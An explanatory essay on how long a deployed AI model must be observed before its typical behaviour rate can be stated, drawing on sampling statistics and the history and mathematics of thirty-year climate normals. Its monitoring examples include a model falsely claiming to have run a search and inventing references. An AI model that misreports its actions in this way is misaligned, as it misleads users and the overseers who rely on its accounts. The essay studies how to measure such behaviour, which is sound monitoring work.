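# How long a deployed AI model must be observed before its typical behaviour can be stated

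## What a claim about typical behaviour asserts, and why both time and numbers matter

Developers of AI language models and outside assessors watch how the models behave once the public is using them, a practice called post-deployment monitoring. In its simplest form, someone draws a sample of real conversations and counts how many contain an unwanted behaviour, such as claiming to have run a search that never happened. They then use the count to state what the model typically does. Pollsters and factory inspectors use the same arithmetic, but it is harder to apply to a deployed model because the model, its settings and the people using it can all change during the count. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe best practice in the field as nascent. They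 list detecting such changes among the field's difficulties and how often to monitor among its open questions.

Suppose a developer grades 700,000 conversations from two weeks of use, finds a behaviour in 350 of them, and reports a rate of 50 incidents per 100,000. The rate is invented, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used a sample of the same size, covering the same length of time, from OpenAI's ChatGPT traffic.

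That figure is less definite if the report omits details about the sample. A reader needs to know the model version, since a developer may release several in a year. The reader also needs to know whose conversations were sampled, since a sample of consumer chats leaves out businesses that reach the model through their own software. Finally, the reader needs to know the dates of the conversations. The span of calendar time behind a claim is called its observation window.

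The rate of a behaviour depends on the unit of observation, which here is one conversation. If conversations average ten replies and the behaviour appears in only one reply in each affected conversation, 50 per 100,000 conversations is also 5 per 100,000 replies. The ratio between the two rates can change when people ask about different things, because some topics lead to longer conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of a public collection of chats, conversations about translation averaged 1.35 turns, while those about learning or advice were longer.

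Small errors by the grader, the person or model that labels each conversation, also have a large effect when the behaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one clean conversation in every 10,000 adds 10 incidents per 100,000, a fifth of the reported figure. Grading more conversations does not remove this error.

Typical behaviour, in this sense, is the rate of a behaviour over the uses a model meets in a stated period. Testers who try to provoke a model with prompts that have caused trouble before learn what it can do under pressure. If they succeed in 40 attempts out of 100, they still can't tell how often an ordinary user will run into the behaviour, because they don't know how often ordinary users write such prompts. Williams and colleagues want stress tests used to find rare and severe failures, and ordinary traffic used to measure frequencies. A low typical rate does not rule out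 a disastrous failure that the sample happened to miss.

The figure is also not a forecast for next year. Manufacturers face the same problem when they sample a production line. According to *Standard Practice for Calculating Sample Size* (2017), from the standards body ASTM, a random sample estimates the fraction of defective items during the period the sample covers. If the process is not "in a state of statistical control" (roughly, stable apart from routine scatter), the result has no predictive value even for immediate production.

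The rate of 50 per 100,000 is exact for the 700,000 graded conversations, grading mistakes aside, because it is a count of 350 out of 700,000. It becomes statistically uncertain when the developer generalises to conversations that nobody graded, whether from the same fortnight or from the months around it. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the institute's guidance on the statistics of AI testing, draws a similar distinction for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers score their models. A score can describe performance on those particular questions or on the wider population of questions like them. The wider claim needs a wider confidence interval, which is a range computed so that, over repeated sampling, it contains the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. Evaluators often report one number without choosing between the two claims. A developer who reports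 a fortnight's rate as what the model "typically" does is making the wider claim, perhaps without realising it.

### The error that comes from counting

Sampling error is the gap between an estimate and the true value that arises because someone observed only some of the cases. The simplest way to size it is to treat every conversation as the toss of a heavily weighted coin, which comes up bad with probability $p$. In $n$ independent tosses the number of bad results has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing by $n$ to get a rate, and taking the square root, gives the standard error, which measures how far such an estimate usually lands from the truth:

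$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.0005$ and $n = 700{,}000$, the standard error is about 2.7 per 100,000. A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so the developer could report a seemingly precise range of roughly 45 to 55 per 100,000.

The same formula, turned round, says how many observations to collect. Pick the largest error $E$ that would be tolerable and a factor $z$ for how sure one wants to be of staying within it:

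$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

For a margin of 5 per 100,000 at 95% confidence, with a true rate near 50 per 100,000, the required sample is about 768,000 conversations. Halving the margin quadruples that number. An older edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Calculating Sample Size* (2000), recommends a stricter factor of 3 for general use, which makes it "practically certain" that the error stays within $E$ but would require 1.8 million conversations here. The calculation is slightly circular because the formula needs a value for $p$ before anyone has measured it. ASTM accepts a rough guess from earlier experience or a small preliminary sample, and advises taking more observations than the formula gives when the guess is poor and precision is critical.

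Neither formula includes time, so 700,000 conversations from one afternoon would give the same standard error as 700,000 spread over a year. This is correct if conversations are independent and the underlying probability never changes. Both editions of the ASTM standard cover only such cases, with a single source of variability, and explicitly exclude variation at several levels. A deployed model's behaviour varies on at least two levels, since conversations differ within a week and weeks differ from each other.

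### When one week resembles the last

Independence is the easier assumption to doubt. A faulty search tool can produce three days of false claims about searches. A trick that spreads on a forum can bring in thousands of nearly identical requests. Autocorrelation is the tendency of successive values in a series to resemble each other. Kirchner (1996), in *Data Analysis Toolkit #11*, a set of teaching notes on environmental records, attributes it to an overlooked long-term trend, a seasonal cycle, a slowly changing outside influence, or noise with lasting effects. In one of Kirchner's examples, an extra birth raises the population count for as long as the animal lives.

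The cost is that correlated observations partly repeat each other. Suppose each week's rate has a correlation of $\varphi$ with the week before. If the resemblance simply fades from there, weeks two apart correlate $\varphi^2$, weeks three apart $\varphi^3$, and so on. Adding up these overlaps across a long series multiplies the variance of the average by $1 + 2(\varphi + \varphi^2 + \dots)$, which equals $(1+\varphi)/(1-\varphi)$. The $n$ values therefore give only as much precision as a smaller number of independent ones:

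$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}$$

Statisticians call this the effective sample size. At $\varphi = 0.5$, twelve weeks give about as much information as four independent ones. *Accounting for Autocorrelation*, a page of university course notes, uses forty years of atmospheric temperatures as an example. The 160 seasonal averages have a correlation of 0.91 between neighbours, so they are equivalent to about 7 independent values. Correcting for this leaves the estimated warming trend at 0.212 °C per decade but raises its margin of error from 0.021 to 0.146.

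The formula is an approximation for long series and is least reliable on short ones. For two weeks at $\varphi = 0.5$, it gives an effective size of two-thirds of a week, when the exact answer is one and a third. Kirchner adds that the correlation measured in a sample is lower than the true one, so the formula tends to overstate the effective size, and that when the effective size drops below about six, the resulting intervals are unreliable even after a correction. Autocorrelation can also make a series appear to have a trend when it has none. In Kirchner's simulations of 100-point series with no trend, a correlation of around 0.5 led the standard test to report a significant slope roughly 30% of the time, six times as often as it should have. An apparent rise in a model's misbehaviour over several weeks may therefore not be a real trend.

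### Stationarity, drift and seasons

The coin's weighting can change too. *Stationarity and differencing*, a page of forecasting notes from Duke University, defines a series as stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelation all stay constant over time. A stationary rate may still vary from week to week, but it varies around the same level, so its past average is a fair guide to its future.

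This no longer holds when there is drift, a change over time in the model, its settings or its users that alters the true rate. Drift may come gradually or as a sudden lasting jump. Changes in users are easy to overlook because the developer may have changed nothing. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events and new third-party tools that connect to the model among the causes. In the Australian chats, for example, writing tasks made up a third to a half of monthly conversations through much of 2023 and early 2024, after which use broadened towards conversational and personal topics. A single category then rose from 34% of conversations in January 2025 to 60% in June.

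Seasonality is change that repeats on a schedule. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) found that students used an AI learning assistant most on Tuesdays and least on Sundays, and that daily use peaked at about 11 a.m. At another institution, *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) found that use was heaviest between 6 p.m. and 1 a.m., rose before midterm and final exams, and fell over the autumn break. Usage times differed even between these two groups of students, so an assessor can't assume that one product's seasonal pattern applies to another.

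None of these three studies measured misbehaviour, so it is an inference that the rate of misbehaviour shifts when use does. A model might invent references in 200 of every 100,000 homework conversations and in 20 of every 100,000 others. When homework is a tenth of the traffic, the overall rate is 38 per 100,000. When exams push homework up to three-tenths, the rate rises to 74, even though the model has not changed. Ten days of observation would over-represent some days of the week. A fortnight includes each day twice, but it cannot include exam season and the summer holidays in their right proportions.

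### Splitting the error between weeks and conversations

All of this fits into one formula. Let the true rate in any given week be the long-run rate $p$ plus a shift that belongs to that week, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of those shifts. A developer samples $N$ conversations spread evenly over $W$ independent weeks. Every conversation in a week shares that week's shift, so the shifts average out only across weeks, while the luck of the draw averages out across conversations:

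$$\text{variance of the estimated rate} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{W} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

For the developer's fortnight, suppose, again with an invented figure, that $\sigma$ is 15 per 100,000, so that the true rate lies between 35 and 65 in about two weeks out of three. Counting still contributes an error of 2.7, and variation between weeks contributes $15/\sqrt{2}$, or 10.6. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 10.9. The 95% range for the model's usual rate is therefore about 29 to 71 instead of 45 to 55.

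| Weeks | Conversations | Error from weeks | Error from counting | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70,000 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 700,000 | 10.6 | 2.7 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 7,000,000 | 10.6 | 0.8 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 700,000 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 26 | 700,000 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

*Invented figures, per 100,000 conversations, for a long-run rate of 50 and a week-to-week standard deviation of 15.*

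Going from 700,000 to seven million conversations in the same fortnight adds almost no precision. A hundred thousand conversations over eight weeks give a more precise estimate than either. If neighbouring weeks resemble each other, the effective number of weeks replaces $W$, and the short windows become even less precise by comparison. A long window with few observations is no use either. With 70,000 conversations the counting error is nearly as large as the weekly error, and it would dominate for much rarer behaviours.

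The same arithmetic applies to calibrating instruments. *Type A evaluations for calibration designs*, in NIST's statistics handbook, splits measurement error into the instrument's short-term imprecision and changes from day to day. NIST warns that when the day-to-day changes dominate, adding measurements to the same calibration will not appreciably reduce the uncertainty.

In one large public record, weeks plainly differ by more than chance. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a textbook chapter on quality control, tabulates twenty weeks of visits to major emergency departments in Britain's National Health Service, about 280,000 a week. Over the whole period, 4.7% of patients were not seen within four hours. With that many patients, chance alone should move the weekly figure by about 0.04 percentage points. The standard deviation calculated from the table is 0.43 points,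 about eleven times larger. An observer who had only weeks 13 and 14 would have counted more than half a million visits and reported 4.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.16% to 4.27%, but the figure for week 15 was 5.4%.

According to the chapter, nothing special happened in those twenty weeks; the process usually varies more than the coin-toss formula allows. Statisticians call this overdispersion, and it is easiest to see in very large samples, where the counting error is small enough for it to show. David Laney, who devised a control chart to deal with it, explains the cause in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*: "Some days it's hot and some days it's cold." A chatbot's weekly error rate might be more or less steady than these hospital waits, but the example shows that a very large count is not evidence of steadiness.

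So the developer needs a value for $\sigma$, and two weeks of data can hardly supply one. The method in *Analysis*, another page of NIST's handbook, is to average the measurements within each period and then take the standard deviation of those averages. (For a model's weekly rates, the developer would also subtract the part explained by counting error.) Two weeks give only two averages, so the estimate rests on a single difference. If the true $\sigma$ were 15, that estimate could easily come out below 1 or above 30. NIST considers a short-term standard deviation unreliable if it has fewer than ten degrees of freedom, and the same rule applied to weekly averages would require eleven weeks. Perhaps the most awkward feature of a short window is that the developer has almost no way to find out how imprecise its result is.

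### Too short and too long

An observer who uses too short a window can mistake a passing state for the usual one, as with the hospital fortnight. A longer window fixes this only if the model's behaviour stays the same throughout. Suppose a model shows a behaviour at a rate of 80 per 100,000 for six weeks, then the developer fixes the cause and the rate falls to 20 and stays there. A twelve-week window with the fix in the middle is too long, because it averages in behaviour that has ended. It gives a rate of 50, which was not the model's rate in any of the twelve weeks.

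Williams and colleagues write that the best window for sampling a model's traffic "is not obvious", because a long window gives broader coverage and more protection against seasonal swings, while the latest data may look more like future traffic. They used long windows of past traffic for their forecasts and afterwards suspected that recent data would have worked better. Climatologists, who conventionally describe a place's climate by a thirty-year average, face the same trade-off.

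When the underlying rate drifts slowly, observing for longer averages out more of the week-to-week variation but makes the average more out of date. Suppose the rate climbs by 2 per 100,000 every week, with the same invented $\sigma$ of 15 and 700,000 conversations. The average over $W$ weeks then lags behind the latest week's rate by $W-1$ per 100,000, which is 1 for two weeks and 11 for twelve. The typical error, the square root of the variance plus the squared lag, is 11.0 for two weeks, 8.3 for five and 12.1 for twelve. Without the drift, it would be 5.1 for twelve weeks.

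## The thirty-year climate normal

A climate normal is the average of a weather measurement at one place, such as Sydney's January temperature, over a standard period, usually 30 years. When a weather service calls a month two degrees warmer than normal, it means that the month's average temperature was two degrees above this figure.

The word "normal" entered the meteorological literature in 1840, according to *The Role of Climatological Normals in a Changing Climate* (Trewin, 2007), a technical report for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate. In 1872 the International Meteorological Committee resolved to compile averages over a uniform period so that stations could be compared. For much of the following century, meteorologists generally believed that climate was essentially constant over decades and centuries, and that an average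 from any period differed from the constant value only through sampling error. A long enough average would therefore approach that value. After much discussion, meteorologists chose 30 years, and in 1935 the Committee's Warsaw conference recommended 1901–1930 as the standard period worldwide.

According to the WMO's guidelines on calculating normals (2017), 30 years became the standard mainly because meteorologists had only 30 years of data to summarise when they first recommended it. *Estimation and Extrapolation of Climate Normals and Climatic Trends* (Livezey, Vinnikov and colleagues, 2007) gives a reasonable defence of that length, describing it as a compromise that climatologists long considered acceptable, since a shorter average picks up too much year-to-year noise and the climate itself may change too much during a longer one.

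Scientists no longer believe that climate is constant. Trewin cites an estimate that the world warmed by about 0.6 °C during the twentieth century, and adds that even without human influence, climate might have no steady state, only fluctuations on many timescales. If so, there is no true average for a longer record to reveal.

### A benchmark and a forecast

People use normals as a benchmark for judging recent weather and as a forecast of the weather a place is likely to have. In a stable climate, one average serves both purposes. In a warming climate, the best forecast comes from recent years, so the average needs frequent updating, but a benchmark is more useful if it stays fixed. Each time the benchmark changes, researchers must recalculate every dataset expressed as departures from it, and a year that was "above average" can become "below average" with no change in the measurements.

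For decades, WMO's rules for choosing the 30-year period conflicted. In 1956 it recommended the most recent 30 years up to a year ending in 0, which then meant 1921–1950. But its Technical Regulations continued to define the standard periods as 1901–1930, 1931–1960 and 1961–1990, which do not overlap. Researchers and weather services therefore used different baselines, and their comparisons were inconsistent, as PreventionWeb reported.

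In 2015 the World Meteorological Congress, which sets WMO's regulations, gave the two uses separate averages. The standard normal now covers the most recent 30 years ending in a year that ends in 0, and services recalculate it every decade. The years 1961–1990 remain as a fixed reference for measuring long-term climate change. WMO acknowledges that updating every year would give the best forecasts, but considers this impractical for many countries. The normals for 1991–2020 came out in August 2023, after what *WMO releases global update of climate data sets* (Atkinson, 2023) calls a massive two-year effort covering more than 140 countries. WMO's *Technical Regulations* (2023), as updated in 2025, contain the same definition, and WMO's web page on normals still gives 1961–1990 as the fixed reference. The midpoint of the standard normal in use in 2026 is therefore about 20 years in the past.

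A developer who monitors a deployed model also needs both kinds of average, because a moving baseline can hide drift. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the rate of a behaviour rises by 2 per 100,000 every week, while single weeks vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 15. If the developer compares each week with the average of the previous twelve, the gap will average 13, which is less than one standard deviation, and it will not grow over time. If the developer instead compares each week with the average of the model's first twelve weeks, the gap will reach about 91 by week 52.

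### How complete the record must be

A 30-year window rarely contains 30 complete years of observations, so WMO sets minimum amounts of data. A weather service should not calculate a month's mean if 11 or more days are missing, or 5 or more in a row. It should calculate a normal only if it has valid figures for that month in at least 80% of the years (24 out of 30). The rule for monthly totals, such as rainfall, is stricter, and one missing day rules out the whole month unless the service can estimate the missing amount or the next reading includes it.

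The limit on consecutive missing days exists because weather is autocorrelated, so losing five days in a row may remove an entire cold spell, while losing five scattered days removes only parts of several. Trewin tested this by deleting days at random from complete Australian records, a hundred times for each month, and recalculating the average. With 5 days missing, the 95% interval for the monthly mean was about 11% as wide as the standard deviation of daily values. With 10 missing, it was 17%, typically a few tenths of a degree for temperature. Making one or two more of the missing days consecutive increased the error about as much as losing one more day. The same test on whole years found no such effect, because the weather in one January is only weakly related to the weather in the next. WMO therefore has no rule against consecutive missing years.

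Stricter rules would also exclude many stations. WMO's 1989 limits allowed at most 5 missing days in a month, and no more than 3 in a row. Under those limits, only 16% of the Australian stations with any temperature readings between 1961 and 1990 had records complete enough for a standard normal. Trewin saw little justification for losing so many stations to avoid such a small error.

These tolerances assume that the gaps fall at random. If an observer takes weekends off, the maximum temperature read on Monday is the highest of three days, and counting it as Monday's maximum will overstate the average. Trewin estimates that missing two days a week creates a bias of 0.2 to 0.6 °C in Australia, which can exceed the error from losing ten random days. Similarly, a chatbot developer whose logs fail mainly when the servers are busy may lose records of a particular kind of user.

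WMO also recommends calculating normals only from homogeneous records, in which every change reflects the climate rather than a new site, instrument, procedure or nearby building. For this purpose, consistency matters more than meeting the official siting standard. A thermometer at a clifftop lighthouse doesn't meet that standard, but if it has stood there for 100 years without significant changes, its record is probably homogeneous. When an automatic station replaces an observer who took readings at 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., WMO prefers to keep calculating the daily mean from those two hours, even though the new instrument reports continuously.

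Few long records pass this test as measured, so WMO also accepts records that a service has adjusted to remove a break. Trewin points out that every adjustment has its own uncertainty, which may outweigh the benefit of the extra years. A developer who changes graders halfway through a window creates the same kind of break. Unlike meteorologists, who cannot remeasure past temperatures, the developer can use the new grader to relabel any old conversations they have kept.

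### How many years predict as well as thirty

Trewin also tested how well averages over different numbers of years predict later weather. For each Australian station and calendar month, Trewin compared the average for the last $k$ years up to 1990 ($k$ = 1 to 30) with the average for 1991–2000. The test used 30 stations for temperature and fewer for most other measurements, down to 7 for sunshine.

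A single year always gave the worst prediction. The error fell as the window grew and usually levelled off between 10 and 15 years. The years needed to come within 10% of the 30-year average's error ranged from 7 for air pressure at sea level to 21 for vapour pressure, a measure of humidity. WMO's guidelines summarise the result by stating that 10–12 years predict about as well as 30 for most means and totals.

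As such a window grows, it contains more years and also reaches further into the past. To separate these two effects, Trewin repeated the test with $k$ years picked at random from 1961–1990. For rainfall, humidity and sunshine, which had no substantial trend, random years predicted better than the same number of consecutive years when $k$ was below about ten, presumably because neighbouring years tend to resemble each other. For temperature, which was rising, the latest 10 to 20 years predicted better than random years. Spreading observations out therefore helps when the underlying level is steady, but can hurt when it is changing.

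In the tests on temperatures high in the atmosphere, which weather balloons measure, averages of about 4 to 12 years clearly gave the lowest errors, and at one of the two heights even three years did about as well as thirty. The recorded temperatures had jumped upwards in the 1980s, and much of the jump came from changes of instrument around 1983 and 1987–88. Short windows did better because they left out most of the readings from the old instruments. Someone who saw only the test results might have concluded that the upper atmosphere changes quickly.

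Climatologists can also correct a short record using longer ones from nearby stations. If the surrounding stations were one degree warmer than their long-run average in a given month, Trewin subtracted a degree from the new station's reading before averaging. After this correction, one year of temperature or rainfall data predicted about as well as four or five uncorrected years. With more than ten years of data, the correction made predictions slightly worse. A developer might do something similar with a new model if an older one with a long record has served the same kinds of users over the same weeks.

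All of this evidence is Australian, and Trewin warns that the details might differ in other climates. But earlier studies elsewhere had similar results. According to Trewin's review, the best windows were 5 to 20 years for temperatures in India, 5 to 15 years for temperatures in the United States, and about 11 years for a measure of heating demand in Illinois.

The finding applies only to averages. Services also publish quintile boundaries for rainfall, the values that divide the record into five equally common bands from driest to wettest. Trewin took 379 stations with unbroken monthly totals for 1901–2000 and drew a thousand random samples of each length tested. The uncertainty in the boundaries shrank without levelling off as samples grew from 10 to 50 years, and Trewin recommends at least 30 years for estimating them. The boundary of the driest fifth needs a longer record than a mean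 does because it depends mostly on the few dry years near it, whereas a mean uses every observation. More extreme values need longer records still. WMO notes that in most climates it would be hard to get a stable figure for the driest 5% from 30 years, and that Australia defines drought using its whole record since 1900.

Record highs and lows can keep getting more extreme as observation continues. On average, the highest temperature an Australian station recorded for a given month in 12 years was within 1 °C of its 30-year record, but the heaviest day's rain in 10 years was only about three-quarters of the 30-year figure. Individual stations varied widely, so Trewin treats 10 to 15 years of data as a rough guide to extremes and recommends using all the data available. Describing an AI model's worst week may likewise require a much longer observation period than stating its average rate.

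### Noise against staleness

Livezey and colleagues worked out how many years to average when the climate has a steady trend. They treat a yearly series, such as a district's mean winter temperature, as a straight line plus noise. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation $g$ from one year to the next, and the trend is $\beta$ standard deviations per year. Someone averages the most recent $N$ years and uses the result $\tau$ years after the last of them. The error is the difference between this average and the underlying level of the climate at the time of use.

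Part of the gap comes from noise. Averaging $N$ years leaves a squared error, in units of $\sigma^2$, of

$$\frac{1+g}{(1+g)+(N-1)(1-g)}$$

This equals $1/N$ when there is no correlation. Otherwise, it plays the same role as the effective sample size in the previous section, but it remains accurate for very short windows, where the simpler formula fails.

The rest is staleness. The average of a straight line equals its value at the midpoint of the window, which lies $(N-1)/2$ years before the final year. By the time someone uses the average, the climate has moved on for another $\tau$ years. The average is therefore behind by $\beta$ times the sum of these two periods. Squaring that and adding the noise gives the expected squared error:

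$$\text{relative squared error} = \frac{1+g}{(1+g)+(N-1)(1-g)} + \beta^2\left(\frac{N-1}{2}+\tau\right)^2$$

Livezey and colleagues use $g = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.05$ as an example, which they consider realistic for winter temperatures in parts of the western United States. If $\sigma$ is 1 °C, the climate there warms by half a degree per decade. For a 30-year average on the day its window closes, noise adds $1.2/24.4$, or 0.05, to the expected squared error. The midpoint is 14.5 years back, so the average is 0.725 °C too cold, which adds 0.53, for a total of about 0.57. For an 11-year average, noise adds more, 0.13, but the midpoint is only 5 years back, which adds 0.06, for a total of about 0.19. Taking square roots, the typical errors are 0.76 °C for 30 years and 0.44 °C for 11.

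| Years averaged | Noise | Staleness | Total when the window closes | Total ten years later | Total when the window closes, weak trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 1.55 | 0.07 |

*Relative squared error for a year-to-year correlation of 0.2. The trend is 0.05 standard deviations per year, except in the last column, where it is 0.01.*

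The best window follows from setting the slope of the error curve to zero. When $\tau$ is zero and the window is more than a few years long, the noise is roughly $(1+g)/((1-g)N)$ and the lag roughly $\beta N/2$, which leads to

$$N_{\text{best}} \approx \left(\frac{2(1+g)}{(1-g)\,\beta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

For the example, this gives 10.6 years, close to the exact answer of 10.7. Because of the cube root, doubling the trend shortens the best window by only 37%. The rule also works in weeks. For the model whose rate climbs by 2 per 100,000 a week, $\beta$ is 2/15, and the best window is 4.8 weeks if the weeks are independent. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which five weeks had a lower error than either two or twelve.

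Thirty years is the best length only if the trend is about 0.01 standard deviations a year, so that the climate shifts by less than a third of a standard deviation over the window. Livezey and colleagues found many American districts where seasonal temperature or rainfall had shifted by one to three standard deviations in 30 years. They accept a squared error of up to 0.25, which is a typical error of half a standard deviation. They use this limit, a convention in their field, because they have no figures on what errors cost users. With a correlation of 0.2 and a trend of 0.03, the error of a 30-year normal is just within the limit when the window ends, but exceeds it by the time the normal is published two or three years later.

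Averaging across many districts also doesn't remove the error from staleness, because staleness makes every warming district's normal too cold. Noise makes some districts' normals too warm and others too cold, so these errors tend to cancel in the average.

Trewin found that 10–12 years were about as good as 30, whereas in this example 11 years are far better. This is partly because Australian temperatures rose only slightly before 1975. The two studies also measure different errors. Livezey and colleagues compare the average with the climate's underlying level, which nobody can observe. Trewin compared it with later weather, which includes noise that no choice of window can remove. For a forecast of next winter's temperature in the example, that noise adds about 1 to the squared error of either average. The total squared error is then 1.65 for the 30-year normal and 1.22 for the 11-year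 average, so the normal's typical error is only about a sixth larger. An outdated average can therefore be far from the underlying level and still seem reasonably accurate when checked against one noisy season.

### Fitting the trend

Averages whose length suits the local trend are called *optimal climate normals*. The US Climate Prediction Center used a version of them long before the formula explained why they worked. It found by experiment that 10 years suited temperature and 15 suited rainfall, and it updated the averages annually. Those lengths are close to the theoretical best for trends of about 0.05 and 0.03, respectively. Livezey and colleagues prefer a separate length for each place and season, because a fixed length is wrong wherever the trend differs much from these values.

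Even the best average is too inaccurate when the trend is strong and the forecast is for many years ahead. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a forecast ten years ahead, the best window is about 6 years and its squared error is 0.62, well over the limit. The alternative is to estimate the trend and extend it. A straight line through the last 30 years removes the systematic lag, but it adds random error because the slope is uncertain, and a few odd years at either end can tilt it. In the United States, the winters of 1976–77 and 1977–78 were unusually warm in the west and extremely cold in the east, so lines that start in those years understate the warming in the west and overstate it in the east.

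The "hinge fit" of Livezey and colleagues reduces this problem by using older data. It assumes that the climate had no trend from 1940 to 1975 and has changed at a steady rate since, with the two lines meeting at 1975. The 35 extra years fix the level at which the sloping line starts. At a correlation of 0.2, a hinge fit stays within the acceptable limit for 7 years beyond the data, compared with 3 years for a 30-year straight line. An optimal average stays within it for 6 years if the trend is 0.03, but only 2 if the trend is 0.05. When the correlation reaches 0.5, neither fitted line meets the limit at all.

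Those figures depend on the hinge being the right shape. To compare the hinge with the straight line, Livezey and colleagues simulated thousands of temperature records that were flat until 1975 and sloped afterwards, the same shape as the hinge. But in two of their examples from real records, one covering the Sierra Nevada and the Californian desert and the other north-central Montana, winters warmed and then seemed to level off for the last 20 years. For those places the hinge gives a higher current normal than a recent average does, and it might be too high.

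Some practical evidence suggests that ignoring the trend can make forecasts worse. After the winter of 1997–98, the Climate Prediction Center concluded that its forecast for the western United States had been too cold solely because it hadn't allowed for warming. It used the hinge to correct its forecasts for the next two winters. The corrected map for early 2000 closely resembled what happened, unlike the conventional one, though this is a single season.

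Rigal, Azaïs and Ribes (2018) later tested these methods in *Estimating daily climatological normals in a changing climate*, partly on simulated climates, where the true normal is known. The 30-year average, shorter averages and the hinge were all substantially biased, typically by a few tenths of a degree to more than 1 °C by the end of the century. Their own method, which assumes among other things that the climate's response to warming is smooth over time, avoided the bias. They still suggest that weather services could keep conventional normals alongside the corrected ones, for different purposes.

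### The case for a common window

Livezey and colleagues asked WMO to rethink its policy, but WMO kept the 30-year period in its 2015 changes, with good reason. The best window depends on the trend, which differs between places, seasons and kinds of measurement. If each normal used its best window, neighbouring towns could have normals from different periods, and a map of departures from normal would mix differences in weather with differences in the length of the average. Trewin's list of desirable properties of a normal includes a uniform period, simple calculation and a length that the public finds logical. Several properties on the list conflict with predicting well.

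A common window may also reduce accuracy less than the worked example suggests. Trewin describes a 1996 study by Huang, van den Dool and Barnston, which found that when every American station used the same window, accuracy barely changed for lengths between 10 and 30 years. Almost all of the improvement over the standard normal came from updating the average more often. The formula gives a similar result for a moderate trend. With $\beta = 0.02$ and a correlation of 0.2, the squared error is 0.15 for 10 years, 0.11 for 20 and 0.13 for 30. Leaving the 30-year average in use for a decade raises its squared error to 0.29, so its age adds more error than its length does.

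Tailoring the window also requires an estimate of $\beta$, and a record short enough to be current may be too short to establish a trend. Finally, fixing the length in advance prevents an interested party from choosing whichever window gives the figure it prefers. In the example of the model whose rate climbs every week, averaging over twelve weeks instead of two would lower the reported figure by 10 per 100,000, and both figures would be correct averages of real data.

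## How many years of records it takes to detect a change in the climate

The formula for the best averaging period assumes the trend is known. In practice, researchers first have to establish that there is one, and a slow change can stay hidden in a noisy record for decades. Atmospheric scientists faced this problem when looking for long-term changes in the ozone layer and in the ultraviolet light that reaches the ground. In *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) calculated how long a station must keep taking measurements before they are likely to reveal a trend of a given size.

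They treat each month's value, once the usual seasonal cycle is out of the way, as a straight line plus noise. For monthly data, the number of years needed is

$$n^* = \left[\frac{3.3\,\sigma}{|\omega|}\sqrt{\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}}\;\right]^{2/3}$$

Here $\omega$ is the trend per year, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the monthly noise in the same units, and $\varphi$ is the correlation between one month's noise and the next. An analyst detects a trend when the estimated slope is more than twice its standard error, or roughly 95% confidence. The formula gives the length of record needed for a real trend of size $\omega$ to have a 90% chance of passing that test.

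The 3.3 combines those two requirements. If the true trend were exactly two standard errors, random scatter would put half of all estimates below the threshold. For nine estimates in ten to exceed it, the true trend must be 1.28 standard errors larger, or about 3.3 in total. The square root corrects for autocorrelation and contains the same ratio as the formula for effective sample size.

The power of 2/3 arises because a longer record helps in two ways. More measurements average out more of the noise, which shrinks the slope's standard error in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. The measurements also span a longer time, and an error of a given size tilts a long line less than a short one, which shrinks the standard error by a further factor of $n$. Together these give

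$$\text{standard error of the trend} \approx \frac{\sigma}{n^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}}$$

Setting this equal to $|\omega|/3.3$ and solving for $n$ gives the formula. Doubling the length of a record makes the estimated trend 2.8 times as precise, so a trend half the size takes only 1.6 times as long to detect.

Take a station where the noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the mean and the trend is 0.5% a year. If the months are independent, the bracket is $3.3 \times 10/0.5 = 66$, and 66 to the power 2/3 is 16.3 years. If neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5, the wait is 23.4 years. (The formula gives 23.6. The lower figure comes from the exact variance, which Weatherhead and colleagues use for their tables.)

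| Standard deviation of monthly noise | $\varphi = 0$ | $\varphi = 0.5$ | $\varphi = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.6 | 7.9 | 11.0 |
| 4% | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.8 |
| 10% | 16.3 | 23.4 | 33.3 |
| 20% | 25.9 | 37.2 | 53.3 |

*Years of monthly data needed for a 90% chance of detecting a trend of 0.5% a year, from Weatherhead and colleagues.*

An analyst who assumed independence at a station with $\varphi = 0.5$ would expect an answer seven years too early.

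The time needed to detect a change depends on the size of the expected change as well as on the noise. Weatherhead and colleagues applied the formula to ultraviolet readings from 14 American stations. A trend of 5% per decade would take 16 years to detect in El Paso and 20 in Detroit, because El Paso's readings were steadier. But scientists expected a smaller change in El Paso because ozone had declined less at its latitude, so detecting the expected change would take 33 years there, compared with 26 in Detroit. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where the expected trend was only 0.6% per decade, it would take 97 years.

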